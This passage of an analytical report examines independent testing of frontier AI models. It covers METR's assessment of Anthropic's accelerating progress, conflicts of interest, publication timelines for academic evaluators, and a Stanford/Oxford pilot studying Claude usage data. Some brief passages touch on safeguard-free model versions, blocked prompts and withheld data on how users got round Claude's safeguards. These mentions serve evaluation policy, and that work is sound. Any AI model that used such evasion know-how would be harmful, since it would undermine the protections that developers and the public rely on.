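The assessment does well on disclosure. It also gives reasons why its main estimate could be wrong in either direction. For example, Anthropic's benchmark index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. The company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Readers can use both points to challenge METR's estimate without seeing the redacted evidence.

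METR's record on conflicts of interest is less good. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses the companies' tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. One evaluator had job talks with Anthropic, which the AEF-1 checklist did not cover because of a gap that Bak-Coleman found. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had unusually strong reasons to care about the report's wording. None of this shows that anybody changed a conclusion.

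METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in one way of fitting the data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also drew on evidence that readers cannot see, and judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. This wider range is a better guide to METR's view than the confidence interval.

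The report's claim that Anthropic's progress has accelerated has the most public support, because readers can examine and dispute the benchmark analysis and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Its estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is tentative, and other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

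METR's forecast deserves the least weight. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and METR said it was not confident in its current view of them. Anyone who cites that finding should present it as the opinion of evaluators who saw the evidence and were still unsure.

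## From confidential test to academic paper: delay, credit and careers

METR published its November assessment of Anthropic a week after the work ended. An academic paper takes much longer, because it counts for little in hiring or tenure decisions until it passes peer review. A university group that tests an unreleased model therefore has to wait for the developer and then for the reviewers.

### One test on the 2026 calendar

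NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes main papers once a year. The table combines its 2026 dates with the window from 2 to 9 April in which SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. The rest of the example is invented. A university group tests a model in the same window, with a 30-day comment clause, and finishes its manuscript on the last day of testing. The developer releases the model two days later. OpenAI dated its o3-mini system card two days after the Spanish universities' last tests.

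| Date | Event | Days after testing ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2–9 April | Testing window | 0 |
| 11 April | Release; an embargo tied to release would end | 2 |
| 6 May | NeurIPS deadline for full papers | 27 |
| 9 May | Comment period ends; earliest preprint | 30 |
| 22 July | Authors receive the reviews | 104 |
| 27 July–3 August | Authors discuss the paper with reviewers | 109–116 |
| 24 September | Decision | 168 |
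| 6 November | Final version due | 211 |
| 6–13 December | Conference | 241–248 |

Even if the group wrote the manuscript impossibly fast, it would miss the deadline by three days. A 14-day comment period would let it submit on time, but only if it finished writing by 22 April. The contract could instead let the group submit while the developer is still reading the paper. Reviewers have to keep submissions confidential, but many of them work for AI companies, so a developer would probably agree only if the model was already public. NeurIPS also wanted all supplementary materials by 6 May, so the developer would have to check any code and data by then, as well as the text.

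A group that misses a conference deadline can submit to another conference later in the year or to a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to the main conference. Workshop decisions can be fast. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the submission date for its workshops and required decisions by 29 September. But hiring committees usually give a workshop paper less weight than a main conference paper.

Journals take submissions all year, and many publish their typical review times, so authors can check them before choosing a journal. *JAMA* received Betty Dong's thyroid paper in April 1994 and scheduled it for the following January. That is one medical paper from thirty years ago, but at the same speed, a paper on the April 2026 test would appear in January 2027.

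Researchers can avoid much of this wait by posting a preprint, a paper made public before it passes peer review. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that his way of disclosing flaws in AI models was as ad hoc as writing a paper and uploading it, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. A preprint establishes who reported a finding first and lets other scientists check the work. Slow peer review therefore mostly holds up researchers' careers, while a slow developer also keeps the findings from the public.

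### How quickly the models change

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of what language models can do. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on that index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held first place longer than any other model since GPT-4, for a little over three months according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In Epoch AI's table of leading models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held it only from 31 March 2025 until OpenAI's o3 passed it on 16 April.

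NeurIPS took 20 weeks to decide on its 2026 papers, nearly three times as long as the median model stays at the top. By then OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, and a paper on GPT-5.5 would have described a model two versions behind.

The seven-week figure exaggerates the problem, though. Customers keep using a model after a competitor passes it, so a dangerous flaw in it matters just as much the day after it loses the lead. A paper that only reports a score does age quickly, but one that introduces a better test or shows that a type of attack works on several companies' models can stay useful for years.

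### What reviewers need

Reviewers rarely rerun an experiment themselves, but they want to know that somebody could. For a test of an AI model, that requires the prompts and responses, the code that ran and graded them, and a model that others can query.

The code is usually the easiest to share, because the researchers wrote it. Sharing the model's responses depends on whether the contract treats them as the developer's confidential information. The model is the hardest to share, since the developer normally withdraws the checkpoint when the test ends.

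#### Repeating the test after release

Readers cannot check the results of a confidential test, so the best substitute is to repeat the test on the public model and report both sets of results. Readers can check the public results, and if the two sets agree, they have some reason to trust the confidential ones. Repeating the test adds little delay because the group already has the software.

The comparison is more precise if the group keeps the result of every task and not just the total. Suppose the unreleased version solves 100 of 200 tasks and the public version solves 88. Someone who saw only the totals would put the margin of error on the 6-point gap at about 10 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With the individual results, the group can count the tasks that only the first version solved (*b*) and the tasks that only the second solved (*c*). The margin on the gap is then

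1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

If *b* is 20, *c* is 8 and *n* is 200, the margin is about 5 points, and the gap is probably real. A contract that requires the group to delete its raw results when the test ends would make this calculation impossible.

Even a real gap is hard to explain, because an outsider cannot tell whether the developer retrained the model, added a filter or changed a setting. Sometimes the comparison is still informative. Rerunning the Spanish team's blocked prompts, for example, would show whether OpenAI kept its filter after the launch and, if not, how the public model answers them.

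A test that depended on special access cannot be repeated on the public model. The public cannot query a version without safeguards, so a group that tested one can only show reviewers its records or ask a government institute with similar access to rerun part of the test. When a test can be repeated on the public model, the group should do so in the first days after release and record the exact version name, because developers update and retire their models.

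### The Stanford and Oxford pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, published on 26 August 2026, gives one of the fullest accounts of a contract between an AI developer and universities. It describes a pilot in which outsiders studied how people already use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rather than testing unreleased models. The partners were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR.

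Each group wrote a list of questions about conversations, such as what task the user was working on. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, and software sorted the open-ended answers into clusters. The researchers received counts and descriptions of the clusters but never saw a conversation.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the research on four grounds:

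- users' privacy
- information that could help people break its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company asked for corrections to how the write-ups described its tool. The appendix summarises the agreements without reproducing them, so it is unclear who would have had the final say in a dispute about accuracy. Stanford's rules forbid sponsors from imposing substantive changes, so its contract negotiators presumably understood this as a right to comment.

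Anthropic kept more control over the data than over the text. Its staff read every cluster before sharing it and had the final say on what to remove. They altered or removed 1.9 per cent of the clusters they reviewed for Stanford, covering 4.28 per cent of conversations, and gave brief reasons. They also dropped one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading clusters.

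#### What the researchers could publish

The Stanford group's preprint, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November, about six months after the conversations it analysed, which took place from 25 April to 9 May. The group found that 56 per cent of conversations with a task to assess involved consequential or high-stakes work, and that people led the work in 72 per cent of conversations. Users reworked and criticised Claude's output less on the highest-stakes tasks than on the tier below, which the group warned could weaken human oversight where it matters most.

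The researchers state in a footnote that the conclusions are their own. A Stanford grant supported the work, although Anthropic paid for the data runs. None of the published findings is especially embarrassing for Anthropic, so its promise about inconvenient results has not been seriously tested.

The paper is less clear about what Anthropic removed. Shao and colleagues write that the company took out conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, fewer than 5 per cent of the total. A reader could conclude that the data contain no misuse, but Anthropic says that it shared the vast majority of the clusters describing misuse and withheld only those that explained how users got round its safeguards.

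Anthropic released the exact data that the groups received, so other scientists can redo the analysis, but they cannot check whether Claude classified the conversations correctly. The Stanford group tested its questions by comparing Claude's answers with its own on ten conversations per question from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The answers matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and the group reworded the questions until all the answers matched. Ten matches out of ten would still be compatible with an error rate of about 25 per cent, and these ten were even weaker evidence than that because the researchers had used the same conversations to improve the questions.

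Anthropic's post releasing the data included early results from Oxford and METR and invited others to explore it. On 2 December both groups were still completing their write-ups, so another team could have analysed the data and published first. The groups may well have agreed to the release, but a university contract should let the researchers hold back shared data until their own paper is out.

The pilot also included a confidential test by another university before Anthropic released the data. Anthropic gave a security and privacy laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The laboratory identified no one, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic described the laboratory's work in its own appendix without naming the people who did it.

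Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and it says the process was slow and took a lot of staff time. It also wasn't protecting a release date. A pre-release contract would need at least one more restriction, on revealing the model before launch. But the pilot shows that a developer will accept a short, closed list of grounds for review when it works with a university.

### Compromises between secrecy and publication

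An embargo that ends on release day does a researcher very little harm if the developer reads the draft during the embargo. The Spanish group had nearly the same result, since its paper came out in the same month as o3-mini. The contract has to define release because some customers may get a model before others, as when OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations first. The researcher should ask for the embargo to end on the first day any customer can use the model.

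Researchers can also publish the method first and the results later. This has worked at least once, for the Spanish group, which already had its testing tool when OpenAI's offer came. NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, which would suit the method paper. The results may then be hard to publish, since reviewers who have already seen the method may find too little new in a second paper. A method can also work on public data and fail on confidential data. Anthropic found that some of its partners' questions worked well on WildChat, a public dataset that leans towards casual chat, but produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

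In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone has results. Psychologists have used the format for more than a decade. It would suit tests of AI models because many such tests will find nothing alarming, and editors tend to prefer striking results. But reviewing the plan can take months, and evaluators often get two weeks' notice or less. A group would therefore have to register a general plan in advance, to use on the next unreleased model it was offered. Editors would also want to see that the developer could not block the paper. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this with an unreleased model.

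Citable evaluation reports are already common among nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio. For academics, such a report should have named authors, a permanent identifier and a dated record of changes, so that a later paper can cite the exact version. It would still lack peer review, but a group could ask two or three outside specialists to review the report and publish their comments alongside it, which would be much faster than journal review.

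The last proposal is for universities to give hiring or tenure credit for confidential work. Committees already rely on confidential letters from outside experts, so a government institute could write one describing what a candidate did. A letter from the developer would be worth much less, since the developer has an interest in rewarding cooperative testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to a company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A university could ask for similar access for two referees who sign NDAs. The referees could judge the candidate's work, but other scientists still could not use it or correct its mistakes. If any university gives formal credit for confidential AI tests, it has not publicised the practice widely. Such credit should only supplement a candidate's published work.

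### Doctoral students

Doctoral students have the least time to absorb a delay. In the April example, the student learns on 24 September whether NeurIPS has accepted the paper. If it is rejected, the next NeurIPS deadline is probably more than seven months away, though other conferences come sooner. One confidential test could take up most of a year in a degree that lasts only a few years.

A supervisor can protect a student by keeping the thesis independent of the confidential test, but has a conflict of interest, because if the paper never appears, the supervisor still gains a relationship with the developer while the student gains almost nothing.

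Students also need a record of what they did, because the junior members of a large team can go unnoticed. Shao and colleagues include a statement of contributions that names Yijia Shao as project leader and Dora Zhao as leader of the question design. A contract for a confidential test should allow similar credit, so that once the model is public, the student can name the developer and describe the kind of test on a CV.

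Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. This makes sense for professional auditors, but many machine learning students go on to work for AI companies, and the rule could close off a large part of the job market to a student who spent one week on one test. A fairer rule would require students to disclose any job talks with the developer and stay out of the analysis while the talks last.

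### Untenured academics

A professor on the tenure track can usually still get tenure after one late paper, because the committee judges several years of work. The bigger risk is a research programme that depends on invitations from a single developer. If the invitations stop in the fourth year, the professor has too little time left to build another programme. Contract negotiations also take months, and the committee does not see that work.

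There is little direct evidence of how academics weigh these pressures in AI testing. The closest evidence is the survey of clinical researchers, many of whom would accept considerable control by sponsors. Drug companies often pay for those researchers' studies, so the result may not apply to AI researchers who receive only access.

Before signing, an untenured academic should ask the head of department, in writing, whether an evaluation report will count and for how much. If it will count for little, the academic has good reason to treat the test as a minor project.

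Tenured professors can take on more of the confidential work because they keep their jobs if the paper never appears. A group could have its senior members sign the NDA and run the test while the junior researchers develop methods in public. This would protect the junior researchers' publications, but they would not get to work with the unreleased models, and many of them will want that experience.
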